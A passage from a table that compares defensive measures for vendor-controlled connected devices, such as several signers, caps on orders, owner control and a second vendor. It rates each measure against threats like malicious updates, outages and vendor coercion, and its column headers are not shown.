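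| Several signers | Helps if they examine the update | No help | Blocks false updates, not live orders | No help | Helps if an outsider holds a required key |
| Caps on orders | No help | No help | Limits mass orders | No help | Helps only if the vendor can't lift the cap |
| Separate groups | Helps if groups update on different days | Limits it to one group | Limits it if accounts are separate | Limits it if the attack starts in few groups | No help |
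| Local operation | No help | Keeps units working | No help, and may slow recovery | No help | Helps only if the owner cuts the link |
| Owner control | Helps owners who wait | No help | Blocks updates, not live orders | Little help | Blocks updates, and live orders if the owner cuts the link |
| Second vendor | Helps | Helps unless both use the same cloud | Keeps a service running, but adds a target | Helps if the attack works on only one vendor's units | Helps if a different government controls the second vendor |
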